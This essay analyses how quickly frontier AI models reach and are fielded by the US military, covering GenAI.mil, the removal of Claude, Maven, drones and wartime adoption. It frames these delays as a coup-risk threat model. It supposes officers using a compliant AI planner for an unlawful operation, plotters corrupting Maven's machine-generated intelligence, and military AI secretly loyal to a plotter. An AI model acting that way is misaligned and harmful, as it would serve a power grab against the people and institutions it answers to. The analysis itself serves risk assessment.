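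By the end of August more than 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, over half of the intended total, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). In May the department had counted 1.3 million. Both figures count anyone who has logged in at least once, so they do not show how many people use the portal regularly. The Navy had ordered its organisations and the Marine Corps to move to it by 30 April. For now, though, the wider force has an office assistant. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. OpenAI also thinks ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs a good connection and a lot of computing power.

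### Classified networks came first

ChatGPT and Grok probably reached classified systems before the unclassified portal, even though the portal's security requirements are lower.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 27 February that the company would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI had earlier held back from a classified contract, so some of the military's wait for its models was the company's choice. Under the agreement, cleared OpenAI engineers would help the government on site, and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. Having OpenAI staff on site should shorten the delay for later versions.

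On 1 May the department extended this approach to eight companies. It said in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would provide resources to deploy their AI at Levels 6 and 7. Not all of them are frontier labs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon as mainly providing computing infrastructure, and Reflection is a young company backed by NVIDIA. Michael wanted several suppliers, some with open models and some with proprietary ones, so that the department would never again depend on one partner.

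The announcement did not say when the systems would be available. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract and others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had authorisation to run on classified networks or some were only on a faster path towards it. *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools were already in use for some military purposes. Hegseth had asked in January for GenAI.mil itself to be put on classified networks. This was still a plan in May, when Andrew Mapes, the AI office's acting deputy chief, described it to Federal News Network (*DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

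The best evidence that classified users got ChatGPT and Grok first is a remark Michael made to reporters on 10 September. He said all the work on Maven had moved off Claude "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, which Palantir builds, is the military's AI platform for intelligence and targeting, and it had been running Claude on classified networks. Michael added that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. If "months ago" means at least two, the replacements were working on Maven by about the start of July, roughly eight weeks before the portal had them. He did not give an exact date or say which versions they were.

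So the people who plan operations and choose targets probably had these models before the clerks did. The gap was larger for Claude, which ran on classified networks for well over a year and never reached GenAI.mil. Officers who have clearances and can see what the whole force is doing would be the most useful to a plot, and they wait less than everyone else in uniform.

### Replacing Claude

The removal of Anthropic's models is a test of how fast the department can change models when its leaders insist on it. When GenAI.mil opened, Claude was the only model from the portal's planned suppliers that the department also used in its classified work, according to DefenseScoop. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March. Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September,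 191 days after the signing, and he expected to finish by the end of the month.

Michael did not say what the figure was 90 per cent of, and the share of users could differ a lot from the share of systems. He was also a party to the dispute and had reason to make the replacement look easy. Even if the figure is accurate, the department took over six months to make most of a change that its leaders had ordered, on networks where the users, the data and Maven were already in place.

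The switch was still less disruptive than one might expect from the number, because the old model kept working while engineers installed the new ones. The Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after its talks with Anthropic collapsed. A force that changes supplier this way gets the newest models later but still has AI to use in the meantime.

The department does not seem to have announced that it finished. On 20 November, a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he answered, nor for supply chain work or "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer leaves room for other uses. In May he had treated Mythos as a separate matter for the whole government.

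The litigation is also unfinished. The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that it was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other by two votes to one, and the government needed to win only one case to keep Claude out. The majority held that this law, unlike the first, did not require the government to prove malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*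 (2026).

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic in a brief. They cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of the harm the exclusion could do, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion stands for now. If Anthropic wins, the department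 could buy Claude again but would not have to.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation, but the appeals court judges thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates that changed it. That concern about a supplier's power over a military model applies to any supplier. It grows if the department gets what it asked for in January, because a force that takes a new model from a lab every month or two gives the lab another opportunity to influence it each time.

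### What a delay costs in capability

The length of task that a model can complete gives a rough measure of how far a delay sets a user back. Evaluators measure length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and find the length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If this length doubles every four months for the best public models, a user who is *d* months behind has a model whose task length is shorter by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/4.

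For the 30-day target the factor is about 1.2, since 2 to the power of one quarter is 1.19. For Claude's five months it is 2.4, and for GPT-4's fourteen months it is 11. If the public's best model had even odds of finishing a task that takes a person 16 hours, a user one month behind would have a model with the same odds on a task of about 13 and a half hours. The task would be just under seven hours for a user five months behind, and less than an hour and a half for one fourteen months behind.

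| Delay | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, the target of the January memorandum | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 months, Claude's wait for classified networks | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 14 months, GPT-4's wait for a top-secret cloud | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |

Halving the doubling time squares the factor, so the same fourteen-month wait leaves the military much further behind in the right-hand column. If AI systems speed up AI research, as Forethought's researchers expect, a purchasing process that seemed merely slow could leave the military with models far weaker than the lab's. If progress instead slowed to a doubling every eight months, even the fourteen-month wait would leave the military behind by a factor of only 3.4, and the thirty-day target would hardly matter. The gap depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time,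 so a military that cut its wait as fast as progress sped up would fall no further behind.

These factors measure only the length of task a model can handle, so a factor of 11 does not make an army eleven times as strong. Such tests mostly use software work, which a computer can set and mark easily, and a model's score is weak evidence of whether it could control a drone swarm or persuade a battalion. The score is probably a better guide to hacking ability, since finding and exploiting flaws is itself long software work. The factors could also understate or overstate an advantage if the decisive capability arrives at a particular task length. A factor of 1.2 may then be enough to separate those who have the capability from those who do not, while a factor of 11 would not matter if both sides were still far below that length.

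Progress also comes in steps. If a lab releases a new model every four months, and each can do tasks twice as long as the last, a force with a one-month delay has the same model as the public for three months of each cycle. In the other month, its model can only do tasks half as long. The factor of 1.2 is an average over that cycle. A planner who wanted to exploit the gap would have to act in the month when the force was behind.

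The calculation also assumes that the force keeps updating, because the delay grows between updates. If the department installs a model one month after its release and keeps it for six months, the model is seven months old by the end, and the factor has risen from 1.2 to 3.4. The department does not publish which versions it runs or how often it replaces them.

All of these figures count from public release, as the thirty-day rule does. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview 42 days before it was announced, and including those days would multiply the gap by about 1.3 at the four-month pace. If a lab kept a model to itself for a year, the gap would grow by a factor of 8 before the thirty days began.

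## What separates having a model from having a force that can use it?

Once the Defense Department has put a model on one of its networks, anyone with an account can ask it questions. For a commander to fight with it, the model also needs access to his units' reports and maps, and permission to act in other software. If he wants it to control weapons, somebody has to build those too. The *fielding delay* is the time between a model's arrival on a military network and the day units can use it through their software, weapons and procedures. It adds to the access delay, and ranges from weeks for a staff officer drafting a plan to more than a decade for a major new weapon.

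### Approval, data and tests

Security approval can now take much longer than picking a supplier. Cameron Stanley, who heads the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, said in September 2026 that new contracting methods had cut the time needed to pick a supplier from months to "single-digit days", according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). But he also said that an authorisation to operate, the security sign-off described in the last section, can take up to 18 months. His office is looking for ways to speed it up.

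Eighteen months is the worst case. Sean Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, gives a more typical figure of three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). He provides no data, but the 203 days between ChatGPT Mil's announcement and its launch fit his estimate.

The Army's approval process puts field forces at a disadvantage. The Army's computers range from office cloud systems to devices that soldiers carry where there is no connection. Officials have to assess each setting separately, so approval for the office network does not cover the field devices. A headquarters can therefore have an approved model while its battalions are still waiting for permission to run it.

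A model is also of little use to a unit until it can read the unit's data. In January Hegseth ordered the military departments to send catalogues of their data to the AI office within 30 days. Courtney points out that a catalogue lists what data exists but doesn't make it usable elsewhere. The Army can't use a Navy model trained on sonar recordings until somebody retrains it on Army data, and the retraining stalls if the Army has labelled and stored that data differently.

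Secrecy rules make the problem worse. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, complained in a memorandum that outdated classification procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). He wants an Air Force AI system to help decide how secret each piece of information is, and gave officials six months to begin a small trial. The department has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper alone, so this work will probably take years.

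Testing is slow partly because the services do not have to accept one another's results. Courtney writes that even if the Air Force had certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy would still test it from scratch before using it on ship turbines. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing AI models, but it is not due until June 2027.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies fell short of good practice, which includes involving testers early and collecting users' feedback repeatedly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Hegseth has halved the staff of the office that oversees operational testing, the Brennan Center for Justice reported in March 2026, as quoted in 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's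 Maven AI as a core military system*. With fewer testers, systems could wait longer to be tested, or they could be tested less and reach units sooner.

GAO's newest audit suggests that the second is at least possible. GAO asked officials in charge of ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically, how they were applying the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage.

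The last of the software steps are training and doctrine, the written guidance on how a force fights. The only official measure of progress on them is indirect. In 2022 the Pentagon listed 64 pieces of work needed to use AI responsibly, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. In January 2026, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University were still recommending in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that doctrine spell out where AI may inform or speed up a commander's decision.

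A commander could often use AI before the guidance was finished, though, and one planning a coup would hardly wait for it. The GAO official who led the audit told reporters that the guidelines rest on a memo and are not binding instructions. Security approval and data connections are harder to skip, because the software does not work without them.

### Twenty minutes at home, four hours at work

In September 2026 an official with access to GenAI.mil told DefenseScoop's Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official, who paid for Claude privately, gave three reasons for the difference. Other software could not call the model on GenAI.mil, the platform could not work inside an email inbox, and, the official said, "I can't build agents", which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps instead of only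 answering a question.

This is one anonymous person's impression, and the part about agents is wrong if taken literally. Google added Agent Designer to the portal on 10 March 2026, according to Kelly's *Gemini for Government* (2026). The Department of War announced in *Launch of Agent Designer* that all three million of its personnel could now build agents without writing code. They built more than 103,000 in under five weeks, an official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI 'agents' to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). Vincent's own article includes a photograph of instructors teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July.

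The official may have meant only that the portal's agents cannot act in the other programs where the work happens, which would fit the complaint about the inbox. The agents that Breaking Defense describes draft after-action reports, write descriptions of images and analyse financial data, and a person is supposed to check the draft before submitting it. Agents of this kind save typing, but they do not send orders or move supplies.

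Judging by the usage figures, many of these agents did little. By mid-April they had run about 1.1 million sessions (one person using one agent once), or fewer than eleven per agent. That averages at least 220,000 a week since the launch, but the official put the current rate at 180,000, so use may already have fallen from an early peak. A rate of 180,000 a week is roughly one session for every seven of the 1.3 million people who had logged in to GenAI.mil by May.

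Use of the portal as a whole is much wider. More than two million people used it in one week in September, according to an official quoted in Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is more than had ever logged in by the end of August, so the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok probably drew many new users. Few of them seem to have had much training. When the portal had 1.2 million users, about 26,000 employees had completed AI training, or 2 per cent, according to *Google Rolls Out Gemini AI Agents Across Pentagon Workforce*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news.

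The best evidence on the other side comes from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. In six weeks, nine writers on its staff used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in Latin America, the department told Congress in May. The same job traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to Military Times. That is four to six times faster, with an even larger saving in labour.

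The two claims can both be true because they have different baselines. The corps compared the government's AI with no AI, and the anonymous official compared it with better AI at home. Both claims come from interested parties, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same task on both systems. Slow networks or clumsy logins may account for some of the official's four hours, and work that a person can legally do on a home computer is probably easier to begin with, so I would not rely on the factor of twelve. The list of missing features is credible, since an ordinary user would notice at once whether the inbox connection was there.

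Those features matter more for a unit than for one person. A model that people use by copying text into a window can improve one officer's work, but it can't monitor a supply network or send a warning to forty battalions. Those tasks require the department to connect the model to the systems that hold the data, which it has done most thoroughly with Maven.

### Maven

Maven, the Palantir-built platform that ran on Claude until this year, began in 2017 as a project to pick out objects in images and video, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. It now combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps on one screen, and commanders use it to manage target lists and plan operations. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* includes generative AI among its functions. Stanley said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and that officials were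 extending it to logistics, budgets and unit readiness (Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026)).

Maven took seven years to reach even a modest number of users. In May 2024 the department signed a five-year contract to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). It then spread much faster, reaching every combatant command by March 2026 (Bloomberg Government 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*) and more than 100,000 users by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

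A hundred thousand users is about 3 per cent of the department's three million personnel. They are also the people closest to operational decisions, so the percentage understates Maven's importance and is a poor guide to its use in the infantry. In the Marine Corps, for example, access has spread downwards. In August 2025 the Corps gave Maven to dozens of units, which could use it only on the secret network. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that from 1 October 2026 a new licence let every Marine command, including the reserves, have accounts on any network where it has authorised access. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in one month that summer.

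Even then, the Marines had bought access before they had worked out how to use it. The Corps encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead the introduction of Maven, and said it would publish an implementation plan separately. It had changed at least one procedure, though, replacing the manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. In practice, fielding software means using it for routines that every unit already follows.

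Formal rules also came after the system was in use. Bloomberg (2026) reported that Feinberg, in a memorandum dated 9 March 2026, directed that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a stable budget of its own, by the end of September. He also gave the Army control of all Maven's contracts and said the change would allow rigorous testing standards. By then the system was already in every combatant command and in use in the war with Iran. *PLTR Stock Gains Nearly 2% After William Blair Flags Palantir's Maven System* (Asianet Newsable) has since reported the designation as done, although the analysts it quotes still called it a possibility.

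Maven took nine years to go from its first project to a service-wide licence. That delay supports the timing argument, but the department goes through most of it only once, which weakens the argument. When the department had to remove Claude, it moved Maven to other models within months, and users kept their maps, data feeds and accounts. The next strong model to arrive on the classified network can go into a platform that 100,000 people already know how to use, so for them the fielding delay is close to the time engineers need to connect and test the model.

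This also makes the scenario of a compromised adviser, in which plotters break into the AI that most of a force relies on, a little less remote. According to 3DTested's article, Frank Whitworth said when he headed the agency that analyses satellite imagery that by June 2026 Maven would send combatant commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no human involved in producing or distributing it. If that plan went ahead, one system now supplies part of the intelligence that every senior headquarters receives. Corrupting it would not give plotters an army, but it might delay loyal commanders in realising that something was wrong, and Davidson's account of coups suggests that such a delay could be enough for a coup to succeed.

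### Weapons

Maven finds targets and helps people choose among them, but people still operate the weapons. A force that used AI to replace those people would have to complete the steps that take longest.

The average time to deliver a capability in the department's most expensive weapon programmes has risen to more than 12 years, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). The department has a faster route that is meant to take five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. Eight of those 18 are now under way, and GAO found that the technology was still immature in seven of them. Some programmes on the faster route have ended without producing anything that troops could use.

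These are mostly large projects such as ships, aircraft and missiles, so the twelve-year figure doesn't apply to cheap drones. A better comparison is Replicator, which the department announced in August 2023 to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years. According to press reports in 2025, it had delivered hundreds by the deadline. Hegseth has since promised tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In September 2026 he announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to KJZZ.

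Even if those drones arrive on time, their number is a poor guide to how many soldiers they replace. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its camera, so flying a thousand at once still takes many people, who could refuse. Software that steers the drone over the last stretch to its target makes the pilot's job easier but doesn't replace the pilot. A coup also requires somebody to enter a building, hold it for days and turn other people away, and although a drone can kill a guard, it can't take his place. No army appears close to having robots that could stand in for the battalions in Davidson's account of an ordinary coup.

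American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update to the directive, so these requirements may change.

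The directive offers limited protection against coups because it requires human judgement without saying that the human must be loyal to the constitution. A general who ordered an autonomous unit to surround a parliament would still be exercising human judgement. The approvals are more useful because they bring in civilian officials who could ask whom the weapon obeys, and they also add time.

Davidson raised a further obstacle in his interview with Filan. He expects specialised AI systems for particular weapons to control robots and drones, rather than a general model, which he called GPT-7, controlling them directly. Hundreds of these systems would run hundreds of kinds of equipment and interact in complicated ways. Somebody has to design them all before a general model's intelligence becomes military force. He added that the idea of robot soldiers replacing human ones one for one was a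 simplification.

He was discussing whether an AI company could stage a coup, and saw a difficulty in keeping secret control over so many different systems while contractors and military security staff looked for flaws. Officers would have some of the same trouble. An admiral who commands a fleet's drones has authority over them, but suppliers wrote the software and other commands run the networks. To use many systems in a plot, the admiral would need the cooperation of the people who maintain them or a way to override each one.

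There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, Davidson also told Filan that a plotter might not need most of the machines. It could be enough if a tenth of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Second, AI might do much of the design work itself, as Forethought's researchers expect. A general model that could write the specialised software would remove one of the longest delays.

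It would not remove all of them. Factories still have to make the drones, and units have to test them and learn where they fail. If design fell from five years to six months while production and testing still took two years, the fielding delay would be two and a half years. At the four-month doubling time used in the last section, that is more than seven doublings, so the labs' newest models could handle tasks about 180 times as long as those handled by the model that designed the weapon. Hegseth's order to build systems in replaceable modules is an attempt to avoid most of this gap, since a unit could change the software without waiting for a new drone.

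### What escapes most of the delay

Some uses need none of the hardware and very little of the rest. The table lists them alongside the uses that need everything. The delays in the last column are rough estimates from the evidence above, counted from the day a model arrives on the right network.

| Use | What the model must be connected to | New weapons needed? | Likely fielding delay |
|---|---|---|---|
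| Drafting plans and orders | Little beyond documents that staff upload | No | Days to weeks |
| Analysing intelligence | Reports, images and maps, which Maven already holds | No | Weeks to months |
| Hacking | The networks under attack and a secure place to run the model | No | Weeks to months for a specialist unit |
| Advising units in the field | Field devices, with a separate security approval | No | Months to years |
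| Flying drones without pilots | Specialised control software, sensors and communications | Yes | Years |
| Replacing infantry | All of the above, and robots that do not yet exist | Yes | Unknown, probably many years |

Planning is the clearest case of a task that needs little beyond the model. The nine writers at the XVIII Airborne Corps needed a login to an unclassified portal and somebody able to judge the result, and they saved a lot of time with models that were not the best available. A small staff can also keep its work quieter. Traditional planning for a big operation involves dozens of people, any of whom might object or talk. With a capable model that did not refuse, one officer could prepare much of an unlawful operation alone, but he would still need troops to carry it out.

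Intelligence analysis needs more data, but the connections to that data already exist. Terrill reports that, according to defence officials, Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. A better model in Maven would immediately do better at the tasks analysts already give it. Plotters might want to know which commanders would resist and where their units were, and people with access to Maven already lawfully hold some of that information.

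In hacking, a model that finds and exploits flaws is itself the weapon, so nobody has to manufacture anything. Its users still need approval to run it on secret networks, which Cyber Command had not settled a month after Mythos Preview appeared. They may also need help from the lab, and any engineers it sent, as Anthropic reportedly did to the NSA, could expose a plot. These obstacles add months at most, and they affect a specialist unit rather than the whole force.

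Policy could further widen the difference between office work and weapons. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated approval for low-risk tools such as chatbots, and 15 days for systems that support a mission, such as aids for intelligence analysis, once one service has certified them. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would still go through the full process. This is a sensible way to guard against weapons that malfunction, but it is less reassuring if the danger is a few officers with a very good AI planner, because the fastest approvals would go to the tools such a group could use first.

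For the force as a whole, the fielding delay is much longer than the access delay. Claude reached classified networks five months after its release and GPT-4 fourteen months after, whereas Maven took seven years to reach thousands of users and even cheap drones missed a two-year deadline. A military bid for power that depended on robots would come years after a lab had the model that made it possible. A planning staff or a cyber unit, however, can use a model almost as soon as it is on their network, so the lab's lead over them is little more than the access delay.

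## How far does war shorten the delay?

The American military's Replicator programme delivered only hundreds of cheap autonomous drones in two years. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 drones of a single type, the Hornet, in about three months of 2026, and AI guided most of them to their targets. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributes both facts about the Hornet to a defence source. If war speeds up fielding that much, officers could get decisive AI before a lab or a president had prepared any defence against them. The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran give some idea of whether it does.

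### Ukraine

The drone that Ukrainian units use most is a small one that a pilot steers into its target by watching its camera feed. Operators interviewed for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* said that only 10 to 15 per cent of these attacks succeed. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, hills block the signal, and Russian jammers drown it out within 200 to 300 metres of anything valuable.

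Ukrainian companies responded with software that flies the last part of the route. The Fourth Law, one of the leading makers, sells a camera and a small computer for about $50 to $100 that replace the drone's usual front camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a moving car on his screen, waited for the drone to lock on, and let go of the control stick. The drone then followed the car by itself. In combat the computer takes over for the last 500 metres, so jamming near the target no longer matters much.

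CSIS puts the success rate with this guidance at 70 to 80 per cent, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Some of the people who gave these figures sell the software. The figures also rest on a generous definition of a hit, since the drone usually reaches the tank but may miss its weak point. Even a much smaller gain would explain why units want the guidance.

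| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Drones with AI functions that Ukraine's forces began to buy | 10,000, out of nearly 2 million drones |
| Second half of 2025 | Guidance kits that the company Auterion promised to deliver | 33,000, more than ten times its earlier shipments |
| About June to August 2026 | Hornets that Ukraine launched at targets inside Russia | More than 10,000, most of them with AI guidance |

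These figures count different things (purchases, promises and launches), so they don't show a growth rate. The middle one comes from the seller, Auterion (2025), which had a $50 million Pentagon contract to deliver the kits by the end of that year, according to Euromaidan Press, citing the *FT*. Still, AI guidance went from half a per cent of Ukraine's drone purchases in 2024 to routine use two years later.

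Even while fighting for its country's survival, Ukraine's army took about three years to start using AI targeting on short-range drones at large scale. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and both armies were still struggling to make AI drones work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In one video from January 2024, a Russian drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones.

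Meanwhile both sides adopted a simpler answer to jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable and needs no radio. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, credits drones with 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, but his figure includes every kind of drone, even cabled and hand-flown ones.

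Ukraine has been quickest at updating its models. They are small because they have to run on cheap chips in single-use drones, so developers can retrain them without much computing power. They do so continually as Russian troops change their camouflage and decoys, though CSIS does not give the time between updates. The training data comes from the front. One government platform offers companies 5 million labelled frames of battlefield video, and more than 100 companies train models on another, according to *Smart weapons* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

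Ukrainian front-line units are the main users of these drones, which is unlike anything in the American record. But the drones do not use frontier AI. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that his software is very different from the AI in the data centres that run Claude, and called his drones "just sort of calculators". Supplying these drones therefore did not shorten any lab's lead over the Ukrainian infantry.

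These calculators could still matter in a coup because they let less skilled soldiers do more damage. A recruit can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. But an officer attempting a coup would need pilots to launch the drones and choose the targets. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and flying drones and no infantry, but people steered every machine remotely.

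By early 2024 the Ukrainian military was using Palantir's platforms at headquarters to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). Commanders had previously waited hours or days while data moved between incompatible systems.

### Israel after October 2023

Israel's military already had accounts with American technology companies when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Associated Press found in internal company data that by March 2024 the military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times higher than in the week before the attack (Fortune, 2025). On average, that is a doubling about every three weeks. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes.

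The jump may have been less dramatic than the ratio suggests, because the ratio depends on how little the military used before. The ratio also doesn't show what the AI was for or which units used it. But the reason for the jump is fairly clear. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the military's top information technology officer, said that the war had strained the military's own servers, and it turned to outside suppliers. It could do this within months because the companies had already built the services and sold them to everyone. American intelligence agencies got their isolated copy of GPT-4 only in May 2024, two months after the Israeli peak.

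The best-documented heavy user is Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that intercepts communications for the Israeli military. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered by mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit this. Nine days later the company opened a formal review with an outside law firm (Microsoft 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit in the defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

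That was 50 days after the newspaper report and almost two years into the war. In May 2025, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. The surveillance allegation was separate, but in both cases the company investigated after journalists had raised the matter.

The withdrawal was also narrow and did not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity services to Israel, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to a request for comment.

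War quickly gave an intelligence unit far more AI, but it also made the unit dependent on companies that could switch the service off. A supplier could likewise cut off an officer who was using rented AI to plot against his own government, if it noticed the plot.

### The United States and Iran

On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that he would exclude Anthropic from defence work. Within hours the military was using the company's model, Claude, in strikes on Iran, according to The National (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The Soufan Center (2026) reports that the user was Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and that it could lawfully keep using Claude through a six-month phase-out.

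In the Iran war, the US military used Claude inside Maven. CSIS estimates that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before Maven. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to suggest, locate and rank hundreds of targets, and to assess whether attacking them was legal. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* calls this the first large-scale use of advanced generative AI in combat.

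Most of the adoption happened before the war, although this looks like a case of war speeding it up. Claude had been available on classified networks for over 15 months, and the military had used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Nobody has published how many of the 1,000 targets depended on Claude and how many on Maven's older software, which recognises objects in images. That older software had already changed targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with more than 2,000 staff.

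There is no sign in Maven's user counts that the war pushed growth above its earlier pace. Palantir says the number of users had doubled every six months for more than two years, and it stood at about 20,000 in May 2025. At that rate it would have reached roughly 127,000 by September 2026. The reported figure for that month was "more than 100,000". Both counts are rounded, so the comparison is crude.

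The war's clearest effect was to keep an old model in service. The Washington Post described Claude as the most advanced AI the military had ever used in war, and one it might find hard to give up (carried in The News International, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026). The war also did not rush the replacements onto every network, as ChatGPT opened on the Pentagon's unclassified portal only six months after the strikes began.

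In the Iran war, Claude went to target analysts, planners and commanders' staffs. None of the reports describes a field unit using it.

### What urgency removes

Paperwork is the easiest delay for wartime urgency to remove. In Ukraine, combat units have their own budgets for an online marketplace with nearly 800 items from more than 200 manufacturers. They choose a drone, a state agency handles the contract, payment and transport, and the order arrives in nine days on average, according to *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The American services may take three to six months just to approve software for a network. The comparison somewhat favors Ukraine, because the nine days don't include the time it takes to get a product into the catalogue.

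Combat also replaces much of the testing. Since March 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has ranked the drones it buys directly by how they perform in battle, according to its *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*. A Ukrainian brigade learns in a week how a weapon behaves under jamming, which peacetime testers spend years trying to predict.

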